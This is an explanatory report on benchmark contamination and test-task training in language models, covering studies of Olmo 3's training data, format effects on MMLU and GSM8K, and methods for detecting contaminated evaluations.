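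The same reasoning applies to training data. Researchers often call a pretraining dataset high-quality if models trained on it score well on benchmarks. The best dataset in the DataComp-LM competition came from a filter that used a popular instruction-tuning dataset as its example of good text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that such datasets may do well largely because they contain more of the test task.

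Progress was measured as the area between two lines, one for models from before November 2023 and one for all models. Each line traces the best score that any model in its group had reached with a given amount of compute or less. Before tuning, the area was 0.18 on MMLU and 0.42 on GSM8K. After tuning, it fell to 0.03 on MMLU, about a sixth of its earlier size, and to 0.08 on GSM8K, about a fifth.

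This definition of progress is narrow because it counts only what developers get for each unit of pretraining compute. It leaves out the cost of running the model. Llama 3 8B took about as much compute to train as Llama 2 70B (7.2 × 10²³ and 8.4 × 10²³ operations) and performs about as well, but it has roughly a ninth as many parameters and is far cheaper to use. The measure also excludes any improvement that comes from using more compute. The model with the most compute in the study was Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, so the data provide little evidence about what the larger models of 2024 could do.

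### Sudden jumps in ability

On some benchmarks, small models do no better than guessing, but scores rise steeply once models pass a certain size. MMLU and GSM8K are standard examples. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent. These abilities matter for forecasting because experiments on small models would not reveal them.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models at several points during tuning and re-estimated c_e, the compute at which scores begin to rise. They also fitted a straight line of accuracy against log compute, with no jump in it, and recorded how well it described the scores. These are the results for MMLU:

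| Task examples in tuning | Compute where scores start to rise | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

Without tuning, a model needed about as much compute as Pythia 6.9B to beat guessing. After tuning on 64,000 examples, a model on the scale of Pythia 410M beat guessing with less than a twentieth of that compute. The scores then fell almost perfectly on a straight line, so small models' scores would have predicted large models' scores well. GSM8K followed the same pattern more slowly. The compute at which its scores began to rise fell from 2.2 × 10²² operations to 4.2 × 10²¹ after 64,000 examples and to 1.3 × 10²¹ after 320,000.

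Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier attributed emergence to the way researchers score answers. Accuracy doesn't change when a model raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 20% if another answer is still more likely, so steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. They recommended measures such as the Brier score, which penalises a model according to how far its probabilities are from the truth. Using the Brier score did not remove the jump on MMLU, but switching to the cloze format produced a smooth rise, even in accuracy. Scores on ARC and HellaSwag also rose smoothly in the cloze format and jumped in the multiple-choice format.

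The ability that appeared suddenly on these benchmarks therefore seems to have been answering with the right letter. Larger models learned this from ordinary pretraining, and smaller ones could learn it from a few thousand examples. Knowledge of the subjects had been growing steadily. No cloze result supports this reading for GSM8K, and 320,000 worked problems may teach a small model a good deal of arithmetic as well as the format. Results from two benchmarks also don't settle whether other abilities emerge suddenly.

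### Assumptions behind the causal claim

An appendix to the study gives the assumptions needed to conclude that practice caused the newer models' lead. A model's date can affect its score through practice at the test task, or directly, meaning through anything else that developers of newer models did better. Nobody can observe how much practice a model has had, but tuning changes it. If tuning brings every model to the same level of practice, any gap that remains at equal compute is the direct effect.

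On MMLU, the estimated effect of practice was 7.1 points and the direct effect was −0.4, with standard errors of 1.8 and 0.9. On GSM8K, the estimates were 16.8 points for practice and 0.0 for the direct effect, both with a standard error of 3.2. Within two standard errors, the direct effect on MMLU lies between about −2.2 and 1.4 points, so any advantage other than practice is probably small. On GSM8K, the same range is −6.4 to 6.4 points, so the newer models could have had a real advantage of six points, a third of their original lead, without this analysis detecting it.

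The argument also requires tuning to continue until more practice would make no difference, because otherwise a model that had practised before would stay ahead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite the older models catching up with the newer ones as partial evidence that tuning went on long enough, but this is somewhat circular, because the catching up is also the result they want to interpret. On GSM8K, scores were still changing considerably between 64,000 and 320,000 examples, so reaching that point takes a great deal of practice, and even the full tuning may not have reached it.

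A further assumption is that tuning a finished model has much the same effect as mixing task examples into pretraining. To check this, the researchers trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only their compute and score. It was right 73.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.6% on MMLU, where guessing would give 50%. After they tuned the older models on 64,000 examples, its accuracy dropped to about 52% on both, so the tuned older models looked much like the newer ones. But the classifier had only 56 models to learn from, and it was not very accurate on MMLU even before the tuning.

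The most important assumption is that tuning adds only practice at the test. This is plausible for the multiple-choice data, because 30 million tokens of assorted exam questions are unlikely to teach a model much about the 57 subjects in MMLU. The cloze results support the same conclusion without any tuning. The assumption is doubtful for mathematics. If the newer models were better at arithmetic because their pretraining included more textbooks and computer code, tuning the older models on 600,000 worked problems could teach them the same skill. The gap would then close even though the newer models had not merely prepared for the test. Even if their lead did come from worked school problems, they might be just as useful to someone who needs such problems solved.

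### Could tuning hide a real advantage?

The same tuning may not work equally well for every model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that long pretraining can make a model easier to damage by tuning. They took versions of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining and tuned them to follow instructions. After tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before. In controlled experiments with much smaller models, the same change to the weights did more damage the longer the model had been pretrained.

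This could affect the comparison, because newer models tend to train on far more tokens for their size. Llama 2 7B trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, Llama 3 8B on almost 1,900 and Qwen2 0.5B on 24,000. If tuning damages such models more, it could erase a real advantage of the newer models and make the two groups look equal.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that accuracy fell after tuning for the Qwen2 models, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, all of which belong to the newer group. They tuned these models again with a learning rate ten times lower, so that each step changed the weights less.

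To rule the problem out more generally, they also tested five learning rates on the multiple-choice data and gave each newer model the one that led to its best MMLU score, while the older models kept their original settings. The newer models went from half a point behind to half a point ahead. Poor settings had therefore lowered their scores by about one point, far less than the 7.3 points that disappeared. Springer and colleagues also found no such damage in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. But the learning-rate test covered only MMLU, so this objection too is stronger for GSM8K.

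### From base models to reasoning models

The main comparison covers 56 base models, which few people use directly, and the newer ones have at most 20 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated it on 36 models tuned for instructions or chat. The newer models led the older ones by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K, and these leads shrank to 0.1 and 2.7 after all the models received equal tuning. Ordinary instruction tuning had therefore not given older and newer models equal practice at the benchmark tasks. The researchers suggest that developers in early 2023 tuned chat models mainly to please users and only later to raise benchmark scores.

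Today's leading systems are mostly reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The comparison of formats does not transfer to them directly, because a cloze test measures the probability of each answer right after the question, before any reasoning. The nearest equivalent is to have the model write its own answer. Raman and colleagues did this with 27 models, including OpenAI's o3, on questions from 15 benchmarks. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the difference was larger for reasoning models.

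Some of that is luck, since a model can guess when it has options. Raman and colleagues therefore calculated what they call exploitation:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT · (k − 1)/k

A_MC is accuracy with k answer options, and A_FT is accuracy with free text. E is A_MC minus the score the model would get if it answered every question it could answer without options and guessed the rest. A model that scores 60% with free text would reach 70% on four-option questions by guessing on the other 40%. If it scores 90%, E is 20 points.

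Models can often pick the right answer from the options alone. With the question hidden, every reasoning model scored higher on average than every non-reasoning model, and Qwen3 32B beat random guessing by 13 points. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% without seeing the question. Raman and colleagues attribute such results to clues in the wording of the options, though a model that had memorised the benchmark could also score this well.

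These models have no trouble answering with a letter. They do better with options because they can reason about them, for instance by working backwards from each one. The study does not compare models with more and less practice at multiple choice, so it cannot show whether they learned to do this from such practice or can do it because they reason well in general.

A large format effect also doesn't necessarily distort comparisons between models. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put the same 150 questions about the news to six chatbots in April 2026. The chatbots answered 86.9% correctly with five options and about 70 to 71% without options, but their relative standing changed little. Options make a test easier for all models, but they distort a comparison when only some of the models have learned to use them, as in 2023 and 2024.

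Most current models have probably had plenty of practice with lettered options, so that difference should now be small, but unequal practice at other tasks may still matter. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models rank quite differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of math problems that test closely related skills. The rankings became much more alike after reinforcement learning at test time, which requires no separate training examples.

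Repeating the equal-compute comparison on the leading commercial models would be difficult. Outsiders do not know how many parameters these models have or how many tokens they were trained on, and the formula C ≈ 6ND leaves out the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The finding of modest progress per unit of compute between 2023 and 2024 should not be assumed to hold for later models, because the best scores on MathArena's newly written questions, which have no answer options, have since risen steeply.

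## A search for restated test problems in Olmo 3's training data

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could train every model further on a task, but they could not check how much each model had already trained on it, because few developers publish their training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model family Ai2 released in 2025, for semantic duplicates of benchmark problems. The November 2026 revision of their paper reports at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP and for 75.9% of the problems in a set from Codeforces. They also trained models on duplicates of half a benchmark and found that scores often rose on the other half too.

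### Why the corpus has to be open

Interconnects' launch post, *Olmo 3*, offers the full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

Open data also matters for the training experiments, because if a model's past training data is secret, nobody can tell how many duplicates it was trained on before the experiment. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, because Ai2 is one of the few developers whose data anyone can check.

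### How the search works

The search has five steps:

1. Sample the data. The researchers took 1% of Olmo 3's two main pretraining collections, keeping each source's share. They also took all the data that turned the base model into the chat model Olmo 3 Instruct: two million prompts with answers, 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.
2. Turn every text and every test problem into an embedding.
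3. Compute the cosine similarity between each test problem and each text. This measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and identical texts score 1.
4. For each test problem, take the closest 0.1% of the texts in each dataset and pick 100 of them, either the very closest or a random selection.
5. Have one language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each pick is a duplicate, and have a stronger one, Gemini 3 Pro, recheck the pairs it flags.

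Yang and colleagues detected rewordings in much the same way, but this search covered far more text, about 350 million passages for each test problem.

The judge counts a training item as a duplicate if it states the same task as the test problem, or if the test problem is a special case of it. An item that solves only part of the test problem does not count. The team labelled 190 pairs by hand, and the judge's verdicts mostly matched their labels. They also ran the judge ten times on each pair in a hand-sorted set. When the test problem was a special case of the training problem, the judge missed 16.5% of the duplicates on MBPP and 30.4% on Codeforces. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs and none of the unrelated Codeforces pairs.

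### What counts as a duplicate

The share of problems with a duplicate depends heavily on how different two problems may be and still count as the same. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 2,350 confirmed pairs by the form of duplication:

| How the training item relates to the test problem | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
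| In another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| In another natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem, with the same logic reversed | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem that includes the test problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only the pairs in the first four rows restate the same problem. They make up 27% of the Codeforces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. In the largest group on both benchmarks, the two problems are different but need the same algorithm, like the problems about the potter who sells her bowls and Janet who sells her eggs.

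Some of the MBPP matches are clearly the same exercise. One problem asks for the volume of a sphere, and the matching pretraining text is a short C function meant to calculate it. A model could still learn the wrong answer from this duplicate, because C uses integer division and evaluates `(4/3)` as 1, so the function returns three quarters of the correct volume.

Other matches are more debatable. In one MBPP problem, the solver must find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In the matching exercise, the solver must find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The two problems are the same if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1. But a model that can solve the list exercise still has to find that conversion, which is arguably the harder part.

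The near-verbatim Codeforces matches can also be misleading, because the answer in the training data can be wrong. In one problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, with Alice trying to eat as many as possible and Bob trying to limit how many she eats. Olmo 3's instruction data contains almost the same problem statement, but the program in the answer has Bob choose the move that lets Alice eat more. The judge compares only the tasks, so it correctly labels the pair a duplicate, but it is much less certain that training on this example would help a model on the test.

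### How many problems have one

The headline figures are sensitive to false alarms because they count a test problem as contaminated if at least one of its candidates is judged a duplicate. If the judge wrongly flags 4.5% of unrelated pairs, a problem with 100 unrelated candidates and no real duplicate will get at least one flag 99% of the time (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99). Spiesberger and colleagues argue that the judge's errors push their estimates down, because it misses real duplicates more often than it wrongly flags unrelated pairs. But there are far more unrelated pairs than real duplicates, so even a low false-alarm rate can push the estimates up.

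The recheck by the second model should have removed many false alarms, and the 4.5% comes from only 20 pairs. Counting only the closest matches gives a firmer answer. By that count, 90% of MBPP problems still have a duplicate, far more than the judge's errors could explain, but the figure for Codeforces drops to 28%.

The Codeforces figure of 75.9% is less secure than the MBPP result. The team confirmed 1,150 Codeforces pairs, about 2.5 for each of the 468 problems, from at least 46,800 candidates. A false-alarm rate of 2.5% could produce that many. The judge flagged none of the 46 unrelated or only loosely related Codeforces pairs in the hand-sorted sample, but with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, there would still be about a 30% chance of seeing no false alarms in a sample that small.

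The true figures may be higher, because the search covered only 1% of the pretraining data. A problem with one duplicate in that sample probably has about a hundred in the full collections. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have duplicates than harder ones, as one would expect if most duplicates come from people repeatedly inventing the same exercises.

For the murder mysteries in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.40, and none of those the researchers read was a similar problem. In the searches for programming problems, 60 to 85% of the candidates with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates.

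### Exact copies of logic puzzles

The same search also turned up ordinary test-item contamination. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles about a row of houses. Each house has a different value for attributes such as its colour or its owner's pet, and the solver works out every value from a list of clues. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) explains that a program generates each puzzle by first creating a complete solution and then picking clues that fit it.

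Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, with their solutions, in Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning data. For puzzles with grids of 4×4 or larger, the share was at least 70%. Ai2 had reported scores on this benchmark.

Ai2's filter should have caught these copies. It removed post-training examples that contained at least half of a test item's eight-token runs, and a word-for-word copy contains all of them. It is unclear why the puzzles got through. A text search can evidently miss even exact copies if something goes wrong in applying it, as with the bug in GPT-3's filter.

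The copies' effect on Olmo 3's score is uncertain. The model scored 18% on ZebraLogic after instruction tuning, 28.4% after training on better and worse answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. The data for the middle stage contained no copies, so Spiesberger and colleagues attribute that 10.4-point gain to better general reasoning. They think the last 4.5 points probably came from the copies. That is plausible, but the model also practiced mathematics and programming during reinforcement learning. Comparing its gains on the copied and uncopied puzzles would be a better test.

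### What published filters remove

To see whether developers' usual methods would catch semantic duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues collected the decontamination procedures described in nine model releases:

| Model | Published procedure |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Shared runs of 13 |
| GPT-4 | Shared substrings |
| Qwen | Shared runs of 13 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Shared runs of 13 |
| Llama 3 | Exact matches |
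| DeepSeek-R1 | Shared runs of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Shared runs of unstated length, and a semantic method without details |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Exact matches, shared substrings and shared runs of 20 |
| Olmo 3 | Shared runs of 13, with further steps only after a first match |

No single method removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates. Together, the methods removed 10.87% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

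These rates are low partly because Ai2 had already filtered much of this data for benchmarks it used, including MBPP, so most of the remaining duplicates were ones that a text search had missed. Ai2 did not test its finished chat models on this Codeforces set, which may be why more near-verbatim copies of Codeforces problems survived and the published methods caught more of them. The result is a good measure of what a second text search would add after a first one, but it probably underestimates what text search removes from raw data.

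Text search removes a lot, but nearly all of it is copied text. *K2-Horizon* reports 197,149 matches in 88,625 training documents, about 172,000 of them almost exact copies. Questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro made up 84.6% of the matches.

Some developers, such as NVIDIA, have begun to compare meanings as well. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of models for programming, describes a similar step in DeepMath-103K, an open mathematics dataset whose creators used a Llama model to look for problems that matched benchmark questions in meaning. The nine releases therefore fairly represent what leading developers had disclosed by late 2025, but newer practice is somewhat better.

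Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned two open models on the judge's labels, as a first step towards a filter that others could use. On held-out pairs, the MBPP model found 125 of 140 duplicates and wrongly flagged three of 420 other pairs. The Codeforces model found 107 of 128 duplicates and wrongly flagged three of 384 other pairs. Both models were trained and scored on the judge's labels, which defined duplicates broadly. A developer who filtered with the MBPP model would therefore delete many ordinary beginners' exercises, such as adding up the numbers in a nested list.

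### Training on half a benchmark

To test whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. A model that had merely memorised the duplicated problems would improve only on that half.

The researchers made the duplicates themselves. MuSR includes the logical structure behind each murder mystery, so they could keep it and have a language model write a new story around it. In some versions they also changed the facts about the innocent suspect without changing the solution. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced the categories, for example by turning colours into shapes. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 reworded each task and wrote new Python solutions with a comment above each line of code.

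The tuning data included worked reasoning from a stronger model, usually Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers used LoRA, a form of tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

The study used two comparisons to find out what the model had learned. It paired each benchmark with a control from a similar field: True Detective (detective puzzles) for MuSR, ARC (science questions) for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP. It also tuned the model on texts from Olmo 3's own data that had high similarity scores but were not duplicates.

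The table gives the main results as percentages of correct answers. The scores without tuning cover both halves.

| Benchmark | Tuning data | Duplicated half | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | New story, same structure | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR | New story, new facts about the innocent suspect | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
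| MuSR | Similar texts | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Shuffled, new categories and reworded | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Similar texts | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Reworded, with new solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
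| MBPP | Similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Tuning on duplicates raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR, whether the duplicates were exact copies or new stories. The control score hardly changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation.

But True Detective is too weak a control to show that the gain was confined to MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it both before and after tuning. The puzzles may be so hard for a model of this size that a real improvement in following a detective story would not raise its score. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend choosing control benchmarks on which the model scores well above chance.

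The choice of teacher also affected the MuSR results. Opus 4.5 solves 91.6% of the mysteries, and the models tuned on its reasoning reached 86 to 87% in a version of the experiment with three passes over the data. GPT-4.1 mini solves 84.0%, and models tuned on its reasoning reached 81 to 83%. In both cases the tuned models scored a little below their teacher, which suggests that they were learning the teacher's way of solving murder mysteries.

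On ZebraLogic, by contrast, training on exact copies raised accuracy on both halves, but reworded puzzles had almost no effect, and puzzles with all three changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the altered puzzles and their accompanying reasoning differed too much from the test. The results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half the benchmark, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to it. The flat control score is weak evidence because school science questions have little in common with logic grids.

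On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the score on the other half by 7.2 points and the HumanEval score by 11.7, which is the opposite of shallow generalisation. HumanEval also consists of short Python problems, and five different commented solutions to each exercise are good material for learning Python. Exact copies of MBPP, which lacked this variety, lowered the HumanEval score by 6.1 points.

### More than memorisation

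Comparing the halves separates the effects called b and r in the earlier discussion of clean and dirty questions. The gain on the untouched half is b, the effect of practice, since the tuning data contained no duplicates of those problems. If the halves are equally difficult, any extra gain on the duplicated half is r, the effect of having seen a version of the particular problem.

| Tuning data | Gain from practice (b) | Extra gain from seeing the problem (r) |
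|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 21.3 | 0.6 |
| MuSR, new stories with the same structure | 20.2 | −0.4 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 2.4 | 14.2 |
| MBPP, reworded with new solutions | 7.2 | 1.5 |

Only exact copies of MBPP produced the usual signs of memorisation, with a large gain on the copied problems and almost none on the rest. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports a similar result for pretraining, where small models trained on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set did better on the test through superficial memorisation but did not improve more widely.

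On MuSR, nearly all of the gain came from practice with this kind of problem. The 125 restated mysteries duplicated the items in one half of the benchmark, but for the other half they were just more murder mysteries of the same kind. Training on them therefore amounts to task contamination in Li and Flanigan's sense. A developer who removed every semantic duplicate of the MuSR items but kept a large set of new mysteries written to the same plan would probably still get most of the 20-point gain.

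Many of the pairs found in Olmo 3's training data share only an algorithm, so their main effect may be to give the model practice with that algorithm. The number of test problems with a duplicate is no better a measure of such practice than a count of text matches. For MBPP, that number had already reached its maximum in a sample of 1% of the pretraining data.

Tuning on similar texts hardly helped on any of the benchmarks, which rules out that just any vaguely related material raises the score. But the experiment doesn't show how closely the practice has to resemble the test. Olmo 3's data contained no problems like MuSR's, so the closest texts to a MuSR mystery were probably not exercises in working out who the murderer was. Finding out would require comparing practice on the same kind of mystery with practice on, say, alibi puzzles in a different format.

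Anyone who thinks developers should train on all common tasks will see the gain as progress. Spiesberger and colleagues say their results mean that benchmark gains are partly shallow, but not illusory.

### The effect at an estimated natural rate

In the split-half experiment, the model trained on little besides duplicates. To find out what they do when mixed with other data, Spiesberger and colleagues first estimated how common they are. For MBPP, 40% of the texts in the closest 0.1% were duplicates of the test problem. If there were none outside that group, the rate for a given test problem would be

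0.001 × 0.40 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000 training examples.

They then applied this rate to MuSR, for which the Olmo 3 data contained no natural duplicates. They took 10,000 ordinary examples from Ai2's instruction data and replaced 500 of them with restated mysteries, four for each of 125 test items. Another version used four exact copies of each item instead, and a clean version had no mysteries. They tuned three base models on each version for ten passes and had the models answer every test question 20 times. The table shows accuracy after the tenth pass.

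| Model | Half of MuSR | Before tuning | Clean data | With restated items | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Duplicated | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Other | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Duplicated | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Other | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Duplicated | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Other | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

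On the untouched half, the models tuned with restated items scored 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points higher than those tuned on clean data. All three differences were statistically significant. On the duplicated half, the gains were 16.9, 13.2 and 15.3 points, so at least two thirds of the benefit again came from practice rather than from seeing the particular mystery. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%, and the base models started at or slightly above that level.

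The evidence from the Qwen models is stronger than the evidence from Olmo 3. After five passes, Olmo 3 scored 56.5% on the untouched half when trained with restated items and 57.4% in the clean run, which left them out. By the tenth pass, the score with restated items had risen to 62.4%, while the clean run's score had fallen to 51.0%. The clean run's decline accounts for more than half of that 11.4-point gap. Measured against the clean run's score after five passes, the gain is only 5 points. Qwen3.5 trained with restated items was already 12.6 points ahead of its clean run after five passes, and that clean run continued to improve.

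Ten passes are also a lot for this stage of training. Ai2 used two when it tuned Olmo 3's reasoning models on worked examples. The Qwen models trained on each exact copy so many times that they solved all or nearly all of the copied mysteries.

The bigger doubt is whether duplicates naturally occur at a rate of 4 in 10,000. That rate is per test item, so duplicates of all 125 items made up 5% of the tuning data. If each of the 257 problems in MBPP's test set had duplicates at that rate, and no text duplicated more than one problem, MBPP duplicates would make up about 10% of the training data. This is conceivable for instruction data with many Python exercises, but very hard to believe for web text.

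Spiesberger and colleagues call the estimate conservative because the judge misses some duplicates. In an appendix, they put the number of duplicates for an MBPP problem at between tens and one hundred across their dataset. A rate of 4 in 10,000 would imply about 140,000 duplicates of each problem in the 350 million texts they searched. The lower count may include only duplicates that the judge confirmed among the sampled candidates, so the true number could be much larger. Still, the two figures differ by more than a thousandfold, which leaves the rate very uncertain.

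Even if the rate is right for MBPP, it would be far too high for harder benchmarks. MBPP consists of common beginner exercises, while the search found only a few duplicates for a typical Codeforces problem and none for MuSR. The experiment is good evidence that a few hundred examples of a task, mixed into a much larger tuning set, can raise scores on problems the model has never seen in any form. It is not known how often ordinary training data supplies as much practice for a benchmark like MuSR.

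## Detection methods that question the model instead of its data

Few developers release their training data as Ai2 does. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) found that no developer of the ten leading models on one public leaderboard in October 2024 had disclosed its training data. Outsiders can still test the model itself, by measuring the probability it assigns to a text or by examining its output. Most such tests look for signs that the model has memorised particular texts. They are therefore likely to miss a model that was trained on thousands of similar problems but never saw a test item. CoDeC and ConStat work on whole datasets, and each can detect some kinds of training on similar problems.

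### Surprising words

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training texts, so a high probability could be a sign of exposure. But a model also assigns high probabilities to simple texts it has never seen. Min-K%, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, tries to avoid this problem by looking only at the tokens that the model found hardest to predict:

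Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) · Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens), summed over the tokens in E

Here E contains the k% of tokens in the text x with the lowest probabilities. Suppose a text has ten tokens and k is 20, so only two tokens count. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, the score is (ln 0.01 + ln 0.04) / 2 ≈ −3.9. If training on the text had raised these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.3, the score would be about −1.4. The tester picks a threshold and treats any text that scores above it as seen. The method assumes that unseen texts contain more very improbable tokens than seen ones.

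In the GSM8K problem about Janet's eggs, the surprising tokens probably include "ducks" and "16". Training on thousands of other word problems makes a phrase like "How much" easier to predict, but a model can't learn from them that Janet keeps ducks or how many eggs they lay. Min-K% ignores the easy tokens, so it would probably classify the problem as unseen, which would be correct, but it would not detect the training on other word problems.

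### Completing an item and recalling its order

A completion test gives the model the first half of a test item and checks whether it continues with the exact second half. This assumes that a model can recite what it has seen. Fu and colleagues cite several studies in which models did so only after repeated exposure, and more often if the model was larger or the prompt longer. A failed completion is therefore only weak evidence that the item was absent from training, although a long, exact completion is strong evidence of a leak. The test also misses task contamination, because a model that had practised the task without seeing the item would continue it with a plausible problem of its own.

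Some variants hide only a key detail, as Ranaldi and colleagues did with the column names in Spider's databases. But a model that has seen many databases may guess that a table of singers has a column called "name", leading the tester to suspect a leak that never happened. Li and Flanigan's task example extraction counts any example of the task that the model produces as evidence of contamination, but a competent model can invent one.

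The ordering test, which Oren and colleagues devised, looks for traces of a whole file. Most benchmarks come as a file with the items in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should have no preference for it over any other order. The tester therefore compares the probability of the published order with the probabilities of random shuffles. In its simplest form, the p-value is

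p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If the published order is more probable than all of 99 shuffles, p is 0.01. The test can find a leak only if the developer trained on the items in their published order. Fu and colleagues also doubt that every order is equally likely in coding and reasoning benchmarks. If the problems get harder through the file, for example, a model might assign a higher probability to the published order without having seen it. Training on similar problems cannot teach a model the order of the benchmark's own problems, so this test would also miss task contamination.

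### How well the assumptions hold

Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detection and sorted the assumptions behind the methods into eight groups. Earlier studies had found conditions under which four of these fail, and the survey's own experiments found such conditions for two more. The remaining two, which include the assumption behind hiding key details, have special requirements that make them hard to test.

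The researchers tested whether various scores could distinguish the training part of a dataset from its test part, using up to 1,000 texts from each. The scores were Min-K%, the overall predictability of the text, the share of its tokens among the model's top guesses, and the model's certainty about the next token. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For the pretraining data of Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 2 7B, the average AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53 on every dataset.

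Results varied much more on fine-tuning data. On one medical dataset, overall predictability reached an AUC of 0.994 and Min-K% about 0.93, but on another dataset used to fine-tune the same model, Min-K% did no better than chance. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) also reports an AUC of about 0.51 for Min-K%.

Fu and colleagues suspect that models in pretraining mostly learn the general patterns of their data, not individual texts. They describe something close to task contamination when they add that a model could score artificially high on a benchmark by learning its patterns, even if membership inference finds nothing.

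Membership inference can also raise false alarms when the seen and unseen texts come from different domains, because the result can then depend mainly on which domain is easier for the model to predict. Suppose training on school word problems has made all such problems more predictable for a model. A tester who compares GSM8K with unfamiliar news articles may wrongly conclude that GSM8K leaked. If the tester compares it with newly written word problems instead, the training affects both sets equally and the difference disappears.

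The same thing happens in dataset inference, which combines weak membership scores from many items and compares them with scores for unseen items of the same kind. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested CoDeC and two versions of dataset inference on models whose training data they knew. Only 201 of the 335 results were correct. One version of dataset inference flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP for OLMo 2, although the researchers say the model was not trained on either. They suspect the method picked up differences between the training and test splits.

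### Whether examples still help

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) relies on the fact that a few examples from a dataset usually help a model predict other items in it. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) compare this to a mathematician preparing for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone who has solved every past problem learns little from seeing a few more, while someone who trained on other material learns what such problems look like.

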